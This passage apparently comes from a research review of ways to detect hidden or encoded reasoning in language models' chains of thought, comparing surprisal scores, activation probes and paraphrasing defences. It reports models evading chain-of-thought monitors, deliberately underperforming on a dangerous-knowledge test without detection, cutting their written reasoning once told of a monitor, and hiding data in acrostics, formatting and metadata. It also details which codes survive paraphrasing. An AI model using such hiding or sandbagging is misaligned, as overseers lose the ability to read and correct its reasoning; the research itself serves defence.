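This approaches 2 as n grows. The perplexity in the theorem is the altered model's, on the token that the base model would have picked. If the code requires a different token, the altered model can give half of its probability to that token and half to the original one, and a probability of one half corresponds to a perplexity of 2. The theorem doesn't describe how surprising the altered model's text would be to an outside predictor, so it doesn't show that a model could hide any amount of data while keeping that predictor's perplexity near 2.

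Under the bit limit, text that carries 10 random bits per token has a mean surprisal of at least 10 bits per token, or a perplexity of at least 1,024. The highest average for any of the eleven ordinary reasoning models, under any of the five predictors, was 4.6, so a leak of this size would be immediately obvious from a predictor's scores.

A companion theorem gives the smallest divergence between the altered model and its base, but its example seems too optimistic. With 1,024 groups, a most likely token with a probability of 0.5, and a required token with a probability of 0.3, the example gives 0.026 nats per token. But the two most likely tokens can be in only two of the groups, so the other 1,022 have to share the remaining probability of 0.2. If they share it evenly, the paper's formula gives about 1.2 nats per token, nearly fifty times as much.

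The broader argument is stronger for codes that leak information slowly. A code that sends a few dozen bits over a long answer, using only positions where the model has more than one plausible next word, needs to change the probabilities very little. Even the one bit per token in the experiments causes high surprisal where the text is predictable. If the base model gives the next word a 99% chance and the code rules that word out, the replacement has a surprisal of at least 6.6 bits.

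Westphal and colleagues propose examining the model's internal activations instead. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to recover the secret from these activations while the model wrote. When the defender knew the coding rule, probes on the last layer usually got 95% to 100% of the bits right, compared with about 60% in base models. Some of this accuracy is expected, since the last layer determines the next token and the token determines the bit.

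A second kind of probe is trained to recover the secret without being given the rule. After the altered model had been trained on the mixture of code and ordinary data, these probes recovered more about the secret from its last layer than from the base model's in every set-up. They usually worked even in a control experiment where the text had been scrambled so that nobody could decode it. The defender has to train the probes on prompts with known secrets, and they need access to the model's activations, so an auditor who has only the text can't use them. The paper leaves detection from the text alone as an open problem.

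### What surprisal should show for different codes

The following estimates are based on how the score works and use invented probabilities, except where an experiment is named. They suggest that detection depends heavily on the kind of code.

A strong cipher makes every letter about equally likely, so the smaller model's surprise is about log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits, per letter. Ordinary reasoning at 0.8 nats per token comes to about 0.3 bits per letter if a token averages four letters, so even a short enciphered passage should stand out. Well-known encodings are a partial exception because the smaller model may have been trained on enough examples to decode them.

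OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both hid the same confidential figures in a conference summary. Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments in the page's source, while Sol used subtler places, such as the first letters of lines, picture captions and image metadata. As a result, a monitor that saw only actions and outputs caught Astra more often. A surprise score would probably also catch Astra more often, since a block of encoded characters is hard to predict throughout, while a message spelled out in first letters only restricts how each line can begin.

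**Codewords.** A word that stands for something else is surprising at first, but the predictor learns from context, as with Franca and Tong's repeating list of tokens. In the earlier code, "lamp", "river" and "stone" stand for running totals of 0, 1 and 2. Suppose each word has a surprisal of 12 bits on its first appearance. After that, the predictor gives each of the three a probability of one third, which is a surprisal of 1.58 bits. The table compares this with writing the totals as digits.

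| Totals recorded | Codewords (bits) | Digits, if the predictor can't add (bits) | Digits, if it can add (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | 69 | 38 | about 0 |
| 240 | 412 | 380 | about 0 |

For a predictor that can't add, the code increases total surprise by 31 bits, however long it continues. That is 1.3 bits per codeword over 24 totals and 0.13 over 240, so averaging over a long trace hides the code. A predictor that can add predicts the digits easily, but it can't predict the codewords until it connects them with the totals, so the difference in surprise keeps growing. Skipped steps are easier to detect with a weaker predictor, so a developer who wants to detect both codes and skipped steps might need two predictors.

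The developer could also keep the predictor from adapting to the code by scoring each passage with only the prompt and the last few sentences as context. The word "river" would then be surprising again whenever it reappeared after a gap. Variable names and abbreviations that the model had properly defined would be too, so the developer would have to score the baseline the same way.

**Formatting.** Suppose a trace of 2,000 tokens has 100 places where a line break is optional. Ordinary traces have a break at 20% of these places, and the predictor gives a break a 20% probability at each one. The average surprisal there is 0.72 bits. If the breaks instead encode a random message, they appear at half of the places, and the average rises to 1.32 bits. The extra 60 bits raise the mean of the whole trace by only 0.02 nats per token, a fifth of the standard deviation of 0.1 assumed in earlier examples.

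The message is much easier to detect when the monitor scores only the optional line breaks. In ordinary traces, the average surprise over 100 optional breaks has a standard error of 0.08 bits, assuming the breaks are independent. The message raises that average by 0.6 bits, or 7.5 standard errors. A monitor could keep separate scores for line breaks, spacing, punctuation and bold type with almost no extra computation. It would need a baseline from the same model, and a sender could evade it by using breaks at the normal rate.

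A surprise score might also add most to an ordinary monitor when the code is in the formatting. Schulz and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate how suspicious their coded texts looked, and it rated most of the formatting schemes as inconspicuous. Their measure of covertness relies on that monitor, so it doesn't show how surprising the same texts would be to a predictor. This should be easy to test, because their released software inserts each code into existing text automatically, so an experimenter could score the same passage with and without the code.

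### Which codes models can learn

Whether this matters depends on which codes models can use. Schulz and colleagues tested this in models' answers, with the chain of thought switched off, so that a failure would mean the code was hard to use and not that the model couldn't control its reasoning text.

The open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was trained by reinforcement learning to record a two-valued state over five steps, using a code supplied in the prompt. It learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and steganographic messaging within about a hundred training steps, both to near-perfect accuracy. When it had to compute inside an answer to an unrelated question, its accuracy was only 69% after 760 training steps, compared with 50% for guessing. The messaging task had the same penalty for looking suspicious, so the penalty doesn't explain the gap. Letting the model design its own code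 made no difference.

Training models to imitate worked examples was more effective. Some of the six models trained this way learned steganographic reasoning with ordinary covers, but this took 2.4 to 20 times as much training as steganographic messaging, and several combinations of model and task never succeeded.

With knapsack packings as the cover, the Qwen model went from chance accuracy to 100% in about twenty steps of reinforcement learning. The most worrying setup rewarded only the final answer to the hidden task, as ordinary training might. The 35-billion-parameter model learned nothing, but a 397-billion-parameter model got every final answer right by step 30. It had started using the hidden record on its own because the record helped. The prompt still supplied the code, so this isn't evidence that a model would invent one.

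Encoded reasoning is much easier to learn than steganographic reasoning, and a predictor or a person would notice it first. So the surprise score is probably best at catching the codes that are most likely to appear. It would be weakest against a model that had learned steganographic reasoning of the knapsack kind, which the same models could learn quickly once they had a suitable cover.

NEST, which tested 34 models through prompting, also found that hiding reasoning was much harder than hiding information. The models couldn't sustain hidden reasoning on complex arithmetic, although at least one could do so for simple counting.

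### How well models control their reasoning text

Writing in code also requires a model to control what its chain of thought looks like, and this ability has changed quickly. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, introduced CoT-Control, a test with over 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a question from an established benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain keywords or add a given word to every sentence.

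The 13 models tested complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to follow the instruction, then continued to fail. Larger models complied somewhat more often. Telling a model that it was being monitored raised compliance slightly, and longer reasoning lowered it. OpenAI concluded that models' ability to control their reasoning was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time.

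Six months later, the result for OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was very different. OpenAI compared chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, because length strongly affects the score. GPT-5.5 followed the instruction in 1.7% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. In the UK AI Security Institute's own test, Astra complied in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%.

It isn't clear what caused the improvement. In the March study, reinforcement learning on mathematics reduced a small open model's control over its reasoning by more than a factor of ten, but OpenAI's November study found that it can increase control. The effect may depend on what the training rewards. If so, the amount of training would be a poor guide to how well a model can control its reasoning.

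According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December study, recent models still struggle to keep named content out of their reasoning when it runs to tens of thousands of words. The study covers only models that were told to leave such content out, and it gives no figures for how often models do this in normal use.

Following an instruction in CoT-Control is also different from hiding something. Asked to alternate capital and small letters, Astra solved a physics problem in text that began "SuRvIvAl PrObAbIlItY". A person can read this easily, but a tokenizer would break it into odd fragments, and a small predictor would probably assign them very high surprise. Another instruction was to think about anything except the question. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then correctly named the official known as the "masked man on the white horse".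 A predictor would probably assign the description about as much surprise as normal prose. The description contained no coded reasoning, because the question tested recall and needed no written steps.

### Whether current models hide reasoning in text

OpenAI tested for steganographic reasoning more directly by asking Astra to complete a software task while secretly solving a mathematics problem, and then to hide the numerical answer in its code. Astra needs between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve these problems, so it couldn't do them without writing.

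Neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved the problems without being caught. Under these conditions, Astra solved some that Sol could not, but a monitor that could see everything and was told to look for irrelevant mathematics caught it every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra doesn't seem able to hide reasoning it needs to write down, and that the risk may be largely limited to misbehaviour that requires no written reasoning.

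This is the best evidence available about a frontier model, but other results in the same document weaken it. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection, a monitor reading its chain of thought caught less than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. If a model can fail on purpose without being noticed, its failure on a test of steganography is weaker evidence that it lacks the skill. Nothing in the document suggests that Astra failed the mathematics test on purpose.

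The monitors in these tests were language models that judged content, so the tests didn't measure how surprising Astra's reasoning would be to a small predictor. One reason to expect high baseline surprise is that the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than earlier models and more often uses phrases whose meaning is unclear. The institute expects that some of these phrases, but not all, would make sense with the right context, such as the names of internal categories.

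The institute also had trouble getting the reasoning text. It relied partly on summaries, and up to 80% of those were missing for long simulated cyberattacks. Even complete summaries would be poor input for a surprise score, because a separate process chooses their words. The score would reflect the summary's style, and any code in the original wording would probably be lost.

A model may be able to evade a chain-of-thought monitor without a code, by writing down less of its reasoning. In another of OpenAI's tests, Astra had instructions to attack a decoy system. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack until OpenAI told Astra about the monitor, without asking it to hide anything. Astra then wrote much less reasoning, and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some successful attacks had no chain of thought at all. A monitor that could also see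 Astra's actions still caught all of them.

The trend seems to have continued with OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays from the system card that the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. A surprise score can't help with an empty chain of thought, because there are no tokens to score. The developer would have to compare the length of the chain of thought with what the model normally writes on similar tasks, and treat an unusually short one on a difficult task as a warning sign.

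## Paraphrasing as a defence and as a test

Some codes don't change a trace's surprisal, so a developer can't detect them by measuring it. The developer may still be able to break such a code by having another model, the paraphraser, reword the trace. Researchers have also used paraphrasing to test whether a model's reasoning depends on its exact wording.

### How rewriting breaks a code

A generator normally reads its own earlier tokens exactly as it wrote them. When a paraphraser is added, the generator stops after writing a passage, such as a paragraph. The paraphraser rewrites the passage, and the software replaces the original with the new version before the generator continues. The generator can still read the facts and calculations it stated, but not its original wording.

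In the earlier gardening example, a paraphraser that runs the four sentences together keeps the advice and erases the digits hidden in the line breaks, even if nobody suspects a code. The knapsack scheme would probably survive, because a faithful paraphrase has to list the same items in each packing. Paraphrasing also can't affect skipped steps, since they aren't in the text.

A code can also work inside a single passage, because the paraphraser rewrites the passage only after it ends. A generator that uses "river", "stone" and "lamp" for running totals could add up several numbers within one passage, but it would have to state the last total plainly to use it in the next passage. Shorter passages leave less room for this but are harder to rewrite.

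A developer can paraphrase a model's chain of thought at different times for different purposes. Paraphrasing during deployment stops the model from relying on its original wording. Paraphrasing during training stops the model from being rewarded for a code that rewriting breaks, but it can still be rewarded for one that survives. Paraphrasing finished traces doesn't change the model, but can help show whether it was using a code.

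### How much information gets through

Much of the later work builds on *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023). The paper begins with a toy task in which a hidden code helps a model flatter its user. The user describes their politics indirectly, for example by saying they were born in 1950 and liked the president elected when they were 22. The model then has to answer a political question the way this user would. To do this, it must work out the election year and the winner's party, which GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't do reliably without writing out the steps.

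Roger and Greenblatt fine-tuned one version of the model to open its answer with one of 18 bland sentences, each standing for an election year. For example, "To finalize my beliefs, I will deliberate over the matter at hand" meant 1972. This version matched the user's politics 80% of the time, compared with 54% for a version that answered directly. A version that opened with one of the sentences at random did no better than the direct one, so the benefit came from the code rather than the extra words. In two of six training runs, the model failed to learn to use the code accurately.

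To measure how well paraphrasing removes hidden information, Roger and Greenblatt built stronger codes by hand. Their programs hid random bits in answers to 256 general instructions and 254 maths questions. Some programs shifted the probabilities of chosen groups of tokens, as watermarks do. Others had a model open with a particular sentence, state a particular age, work letters into made-up acronyms, or devise its own scheme. GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrased each answer, and a program tried to recover the bits. Paraphrasing removed more of the hidden information when GPT-3.5 Turbo also saw the question and kept only what was relevant to it, because it could then drop details such as an invented age.

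Paraphrasing almost always cut the hidden information to less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte. For comparison, maths answers by Llama 2, one of the models in the study, had an entropy of about 521 bits. At 3 bits per kilobyte, a trace of 2,000 tokens (about 8 kilobytes) could carry 24 bits of hidden information, while the limit implied by its surprisal would be roughly 2,300 bits.

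But 24 bits can be enough. GPT-5.5's knapsack record needed no more than that, and the toy task needs only one hidden bit, for the winner's party. The limit is also an average, which Roger and Greenblatt estimated from how often a whole message came through:

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂[(2ⁿ − 1) / (1 − f)]

where C is the number of bits that get through on average, n is the length of the message in bits, and f is the fraction of messages that the program recovers perfectly. For a 30-bit message, an average of 2 bits means that the whole message gets through about 8% of the time. That would be too unreliable for a long hidden calculation, but it might be enough to leak a password. The only schemes that got more than 1 bit through, the acronyms and the self-devised codes, both used 30-bit messages.

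The acceptable rate also depends on how much text a model can read at once. *Preventing Language Models from hiding their reasoning*, a companion post to the paper, gives the example of a model that reads at most 100 kilobytes, with 2 hidden bits per kilobyte. According to the post, the resulting 200 bits are too few for many attacks, such as those that need a detailed explanation of how to exploit an operating system bug. At the same rate, a model that reads a million tokens, or about 4,000 kilobytes, could pick up 8,000 bits.

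Roger and Greenblatt also assumed that a developer would train the paraphraser after finishing the generator, so they left out codes that exploit a particular paraphraser's weaknesses. A generator trained with the paraphraser in the loop might find such codes, because only those codes would still help it.

Later work suggests this risk is real, but the evidence is indirect. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, by Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, cites Mathew and colleagues (2024) and Perry and colleagues (2025) as evidence that some codes resist paraphrasing. It adds that hidden communication emerged in Mathew and colleagues' work when models were trained against an overseer. That doesn't establish how often training against a paraphraser would produce a resistant code. Weaker pressure can produce codes that are easier to break. When Skaf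 and colleagues trained a model against a word filter, it learned to swap banned characters for lookalikes and banned words for synonyms. A thorough paraphraser would probably overwrite many of these substitutions.

### What paraphrasing costs during use

At October 2023 prices, having GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase all of GPT-4's output added only 5% to the cost, but it made the user wait 50% longer because GPT-3.5 Turbo was only twice as fast as GPT-4. Paraphrasing hardly affected the quality of the maths answers but lowered the score on general instructions by 8%.

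The paraphraser also has to be weak enough to trust, because one that could decode the generator's hidden messages might preserve them. But a weak model may not interpret the text well enough to rewrite it. In Roger and Greenblatt's example, the order of two function calls in a program might carry a hidden bit. The paraphraser can safely swap the calls only if it can determine that their order doesn't affect the program. In other cases, the paraphraser can interpret the text but can't produce a substitute. For example, it may identify a large prime number as a possible hidden message but be unable to find another prime. These problems grow as the gap in capability between the two models widens.

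Paraphrasing can also disrupt honest reasoning. Roger tried having Claude divide its thoughts into marked blocks, a first step towards paraphrasing them one at a time. This alone lowered its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 7%. A drop in accuracy during live paraphrasing is therefore weak evidence of a code. A commenter suggested training the model with the paraphraser running, so that it might get used to the interruptions. Roger suggested fine-tuning it on traces that began with paraphrased passages, but warned that the model might then learn a paraphrased version of the code.

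### Testing for a code by training on paraphrases

Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*, avoids these interruptions by using the paraphrases to train another model. The test has four steps:

1. Collect traces that led to correct answers. Roger took 10,000 maths traces from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. Paraphrase them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this under instructions to standardise the style, with random sampling to vary the wording further. Roger dropped the roughly 10% of traces whose length changed by more than a quarter.
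3. Fine-tune two copies of the base model, which hasn't yet had any reasoning training. One copy learns to write traces like the originals and the other learns to write traces like the paraphrases.
4. Give both copies new problems and compare their accuracy.

If the original traces were useful partly because of a code in their wording, the copy that learned from paraphrases should do worse. The last step uses no paraphraser, so each copy can reason without interruption.

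The two copies had nearly the same accuracy on MATH. Models did poorly when Roger trained them to leave the trace empty or to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, so the visible reasoning mattered. Roger concluded that encoded reasoning did not play a significant role in Claude's performance on these problems.

In the comments, Roger used the small remaining gap to estimate how much a code could have helped:

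benefit of the code ≤ accuracy gap ÷ share of the code that paraphrasing destroyed

Roger thought that paraphrasing would have destroyed at least 20% of any code in the wording. The benefit of such a code could then be at most five times the gap, or about 7 percentage points, compared with more than 50 points for reasoning as a whole. Roger wrote that a gap of 5 points in a future model would be very concerning. By the same formula, that gap would allow a benefit of up to 25 points.

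This limit is uncertain because each accuracy figure has a standard error of about one point, and the formula multiplies errors by five. The formula also assumes that destroying a fifth of a code removes at least a fifth of its benefit. A code that records every hidden value several times could lose a fifth of those copies and still work perfectly.

Anthropic repeated the test on Claude Opus 4.6 and published the result in February 2026. The test used 11,000 maths traces from the model's reinforcement learning and a paraphraser based on Claude Sonnet 4, with new instructions that made it copy long stretches of text less often. The two fine-tuned copies performed very similarly on the 2025 AIME, with 16 attempts at each problem. Anthropic concluded that people can probably understand most of the information Opus 4.6 uses in its maths reasoning. Because the test was expensive, Anthropic ran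 it on a version from before the end of training. It expects the final model to give similar results, because most of the reinforcement learning had already happened and a code would probably emerge gradually.

The test misses anything a model leaves out of its written reasoning, because paraphrasing can't restore it. The same document reports that when Anthropic told models to carry out a harmful side task in secret, Opus 4.6 mentioned the task in its reasoning 26% of the time, compared with 74% for Opus 4.5.

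In April 2026, Anthropic reported that paraphrasing did not reduce Claude Mythos Preview's performance on maths problems either. There was more reason to suspect hidden reasoning in this model because a technical error had exposed its chains of thought to the reward code in 8% of training episodes, compared with less than 0.01% for Opus 4.6. Rewards that depend on the reasoning text can teach a model to hide things.

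Anthropic also believes that Mythos Preview gets a small benefit from meaningless filler such as "1 2 3", which gives it room for extra computation. A paraphrase of similar length would give it the same room, so the test would not detect the benefit. Anthropic considers filler much less risky than a code, because filler doesn't let the model build one step on another from token to token.

The test gives the generator little opportunity to fake the result. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, warns that a model might deliberately fail when researchers ask it to reason in code. In this test, the researchers use traces that the generator already wrote during training, and they grade copies of its base model.

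### How the test can mislead

Anwar and colleagues argue that either result has an innocent and a worrying explanation. If the two copies do equally well, there may have been no code. But the paraphraser may have preserved a code that both copies then learned, or the base model may have failed to learn the code even from the original traces. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the paraphraser may have removed a useful code. It may also have dropped real reasoning steps or written in a style that is harder to learn. Roger's own post raises several of these possibilities.

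To see how often paraphrasing fails to remove a code, they planted six simple codes in summaries of loan applications, each marking the applicant as English or Welsh. A model had to accept or reject each applicant based on the summary, and the correct decision was to accept English applicants and reject Welsh ones. The applicants' finances predicted the correct decision only about 70% of the time, so a model needed the code to do much better. After fine-tuning on examples, the model made the correct decision every time with all six codes.

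The experiment used two sets of paraphrasing instructions. The mild set was adapted from Roger's, and the aggressive set told the paraphraser to disrupt formatting, word choice and sentence structure. The table shows how often the model still made the correct decision after paraphrasing, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Summary for an English / a Welsh applicant | After mild paraphrasing | After aggressive paraphrasing |
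| --- | --- | --- |
| Headings in capitals / in lower case | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered list / dashed list | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" / "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active sentences / passive sentences | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral tone / sceptical tone with invented risk categories | 100% | 95% |
| Background described favourably / unfavourably | 100% | 100% |

Mild paraphrasing fully removed only the code based on active and passive sentences. Neither version had much effect on the last two codes, which are part of the meaning a paraphraser is supposed to keep. *Conceptual Steganography* (Zhou and May, 2026) likewise found that information carried by the pattern of reasoning steps can survive ordinary paraphrasing, but that a paraphraser told what to look for removed much of it.

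Aggressive paraphrasing also damaged the content. A language model that compared the summaries before and after found damage in 16%, against 3% with mild paraphrasing. In one case, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of the same amount. In another, 12 years became "a decade and a half". Errors like these could make the copy that learns from paraphrases do worse even when the original traces contain no code.

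The 38% figure is well below chance, so the aggressive paraphraser seems to have partly reversed the "employment" and "job" code, perhaps by swapping one word for the other. The original model would misread the reversed code, but a new model could learn it from the paraphrases. Anwar and colleagues tested only the paraphrasing step and didn't train new models on the paraphrased summaries. Their results show that this step can fail, but they don't show how often the full test would give a wrong answer.

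They also acknowledge that codes that emerge in reinforcement learning may be messier and easier to break than planted ones, and that maths offers fewer ways to hide information in meaning than loan summaries do. A code carried by a text's meaning is also partly visible. A monitor might notice that a summary treats a degree as a weakness, without realising that this stood for the applicant's nationality.

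### Training a paraphraser to decode

Anwar and colleagues also trained a paraphraser to make coded reasoning useful to other models. They measured hidden content by the steganographic gap, which is how much more a trace helps the model that wrote it than a trusted model that doesn't know the code. A paraphraser can close this gap by destroying the code, so the trace helps neither model, or by translating it, so the trace helps both.

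Their generator tracked a coin through a series of flips, writing "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to rewrite the generator's traces. The reward increased as the gap shrank, and a penalty for rewrites that changed the generator's answer discouraged the small model from destroying the code.

The resulting paraphraser nearly eliminated the gap. Its paraphrases were much more useful to the trusted model than the originals, and about as useful to the generator. A second paraphraser, rewarded for preserving the answer but not for closing the gap, didn't achieve this.

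A translation is more useful to a monitor than a trace without the code, because it shows what the generator was computing. But the method needs tasks with known answers and a trusted model that can use the translation. A paraphraser might also earn the reward by solving the puzzle itself and writing the answer into the trace, so a developer should check that the rewritten steps match the original ones. The code was also very small, with four codewords for two states, and it isn't clear whether the method would work on a larger one.

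### Paraphrasing compared with surprisal

Paraphrasing can break codes that no surprise score would detect. One example is an encrypted message that leaves the token probabilities unchanged. The receiver usually needs the exact tokens to decode it, and paraphrasing replaces them. However, the developer doesn't learn that there was a message, and the generator can still encode another.

A surprise score leaves the trace unchanged and can show which passage caused an alarm. It also takes much less computation than paraphrasing, because a predictor only reads the trace, while a paraphraser has to write a new one. The fine-tuning test takes even more computation than paraphrasing and gives one result for thousands of traces together, so it can't identify the suspicious ones.

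Poor understanding also does more harm in a paraphraser than in a predictor. A predictor that doesn't understand a passage may give it a misleading score, but the passage remains intact. If a paraphraser turns annual expenses into monthly ones, the generator continues from the wrong figure. Given o3's "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", a paraphraser might copy the phrase, delete it or replace it with an invented but sensible sentence. A monitor that saw only the invented sentence would be reading reasoning that the generator never produced. Developers who paraphrase should therefore keep the original traces and score those.

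A developer could also score each trace before and after paraphrasing:

drop = total surprisal of the original − total surprisal of the paraphrase

Total surprisal is better than the mean here, because paraphrasing changes the number of tokens. A large drop would mean that much of the surprise came from the wording, which could be a sign of a code or of an unusual style. For example, the eight tokens of GPT-OSS-20B's "Check no extra trick: cross product magnitude?" have a total surprisal of about 46 nats, and a version in full sentences might have far less, although nothing is hidden. The developer would therefore need to know how large the drop usually is for ordinary traces by the same model. The test would also miss a code that leaves the probabilities of the text exactly unchanged, because the original and its paraphrases would both look ordinary.

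The score after paraphrasing might be more useful for finding skipped steps, because paraphrasing every trace into the same plain style would remove some of the differences between models that make ordinary surprisal hard to interpret. In the apple problem, "twelve" would still be surprising in the rewritten trace if the unit price was missing. But a paraphraser might fill in "at two dollars each" and so remove the evidence.

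The experiments by Roger, by Roger and Greenblatt, and by Anwar and colleagues measured accuracy, recovered bits and overlap in wording, so they don't show how well either comparison would work. The loan summaries would be a good place to start because they come with six known codes and two paraphrased versions of each summary, and testing would only require running a predictor on the existing text.

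## When the predictor lacks the concepts the reasoning uses

A high surprise score can mean that the generator is writing in code, or just that it is using a concept the predictor lacks. Suppose a generator has to find the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 13. It writes, "13 is prime, so I can replace the exponent 100 with 4." This is correct because, by Fermat's little theorem, 7¹² leaves a remainder of 1, so subtracting 12 from the exponent doesn't change the remainder. Doing this eight times leaves 7⁴, which is 2,401 and has a remainder of 9. In another trace, the same generator writes, "I'll try the input 4 first", and uses the 4 as code for a running total.

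A predictor that never learned the theorem might give a probability of 1/64 to each of 64 exponents in the sentence about 13, and to each of 64 inputs in the other sentence. Each 4 then has a surprisal of 6 bits. The corrections described earlier don't separate them either. The generator gives each 4 a probability near 1, so subtracting its surprisal leaves about 6 bits for each. Subtracting the predictor's expected surprisal leaves zero in both cases, and each 4 has a rank of 1. No formula based on these probabilities can distinguish the theorem from the code, because the probabilities are the same.

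The developer could add a short explanation of Fermat's theorem to the predictor's input and score both sentences again. If the predictor can apply the theorem, the surprisal of the exponent should fall towards zero, while that of the hidden total should stay at 6 bits. This method is untested. A large fall in the exponent's surprisal would be good evidence that the step is legitimate. If it doesn't fall, the developer would learn much less, because the predictor may be too weak to use the explanation, or the developer may have picked the wrong theorem.

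A predictor can also miss the meaning of a sentence that it finds easy to predict. In algebra, a "simple" group is one that can't be broken down into smaller groups in a certain way, and some simple groups are enormously complicated. A predictor that has learned only the everyday meaning of "simple" might still give the word a probability of one quarter after "this group is", so its surprisal would be 2 bits whether the claim is true or false. A generator could also give a common phrase a private meaning, such as using "the standard approach" to mean the version of a program that contains a backdoor. Training on more algebra might help the predictor with "simple", but general knowledge would not reveal the private meaning.

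### Choosing a predictor

The table shows what different predictors might make of the two 4s. The figures are invented.

| Predictor | Exponent 4, from the theorem (bits) | Input 4, as a code (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small model that lacks the theorem | 6 | 6 |
| Large model from another family | about 0 | 6 |
| Earlier checkpoint that knew the theorem but not the code | about 0 | 6 |
| Earlier checkpoint that knew neither | 6 | 6 |
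| Copy that learned both from the generator's traces | about 0 | about 0 |

A large model from another family does well as the predictor here, but it takes more compute and is harder to trust. It is also worse at revealing skipped calculations, because it can do more of them itself. For ordinary traces, the predictor's family may not matter much. In the maths data discussed earlier, predictors from two developers ranked eleven generators in almost the same order. Those traces contained no known codes, so the result doesn't show which family would be best at exposing a code.

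An earlier checkpoint is a copy of the generator saved partway through training. It shares the generator's tokenizer and much of its knowledge and style, so a high score points to something that later training changed, which could be either a code or a new skill. The developer also has to guess when a code might have appeared, and the checkpoint is as large as the generator, so scoring takes more compute than with a small predictor. A second training run from the same starting point might produce a model with the generator's skills but not its code, since separate runs can develop differently. However, few developers would train a frontier model twice for this purpose.

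A predictor distilled from the generator, meaning one trained to imitate its output, would share more of the generator's concepts and give fewer false alarms, but it might also learn the hidden code from the traces it was trained on. The draft model in speculative decoding provides scores without extra computation, but Ivanova and colleagues warned that it can have the same problem.

The problem comes from how drafting works. In the standard method, the generator accepts a proposed token v with probability min(1, p(v)/q(v)), where p is the generator's probability and q is the draft model's. Averaged over proposals,

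chance of acceptance = Σ min(p(v), q(v))

Suppose the generator gives the codeword "river" a probability of 0.9 and the draft model gives it one in 4,096. The generator can accept at most about 10% of the draft model's proposals at that position. A developer who wants faster output will train the draft model to agree with the generator more often. If the draft model's probability for "river" rises to 0.9, the word's surprisal falls from 12 bits to 0.15, so the training that speeds up output also makes the draft model a worse detector. Some draft modules take the generator's activations as input, which gives them direct access to the hidden material.

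One advantage of the draft model is that the system already has both models' probabilities, so it can subtract the generator's surprisal from the draft model's without extra compute. A developer could also keep an old draft model that has never seen the generator's recent output and use it only for scoring. This would take a little extra compute.

### What weaker models can follow

A model can often use a step that it could not have predicted. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, give the example of a competition problem that becomes easy with the identity

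n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)²

A weak model might never produce the identity n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)² on its own. Once it has the identity, though, it can set n to 28 and find that the square root of 28 × 29 × 30 × 31 + 1 is 869.

Bachmann and colleagues tested this by giving a weaker model the beginning of a stronger model's trace and letting it finish. The first 20% was enough to clearly improve the weaker model's results on competition problems it had previously failed. Qwen3-0.6B benefited from traces by Qwen3-32B and, to a lesser extent, from those by GPT-OSS-20B, which is from another family and writes very differently.

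They also found that people are poor judges of which steps a model lacks. One small model set up and solved most of a system of equations without much trouble, but often failed at the end, where it only had to substitute a known value and add two numbers. A developer may therefore guess wrong about which concepts a predictor lacks.

*Reasoning Relay* (2025) also reports better transfer within a model family. When smaller models took over maths solutions from Llama-3.1-70B, Llama-3.1-8B reached 42% to 50% accuracy and Gemma-3-1B reached 36% to 42%. But Llama-3.1-8B has about eight times as many parameters, so size may explain the difference.

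A model can succeed with another model's trace without following the reasoning. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave traces from three stronger models to four weaker ones. On AIME problems, the weaker models scored 16% to 46% alone but almost matched the stronger models when given the complete traces. The researchers then revealed each trace in ten stages. When the weaker models had to answer at once, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only after the trace had stated the answer. When they could continue reasoning, 88% of their first correct answers came before that point. Whether a weaker model builds on a trace's ideas or just copies its answer can therefore depend on whether it is allowed to keep reasoning.

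More capable models don't necessarily write traces that weaker models can use. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 traces from 12 models and had two small models continue from partial traces. More accurate models tended to write less helpful traces (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked eleventh for helpfulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking was an exception, ranking third for accuracy and first for helpfulness.

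The ranking also suggests that predictable text isn't always useful. Magistral-Small had the lowest mean surprisal of the eleven models in the earlier table, but its traces were the least helpful here. The comparison is loose because the studies used different problems, and Magistral's traces were relatively long in the earlier study but relatively short in this one.

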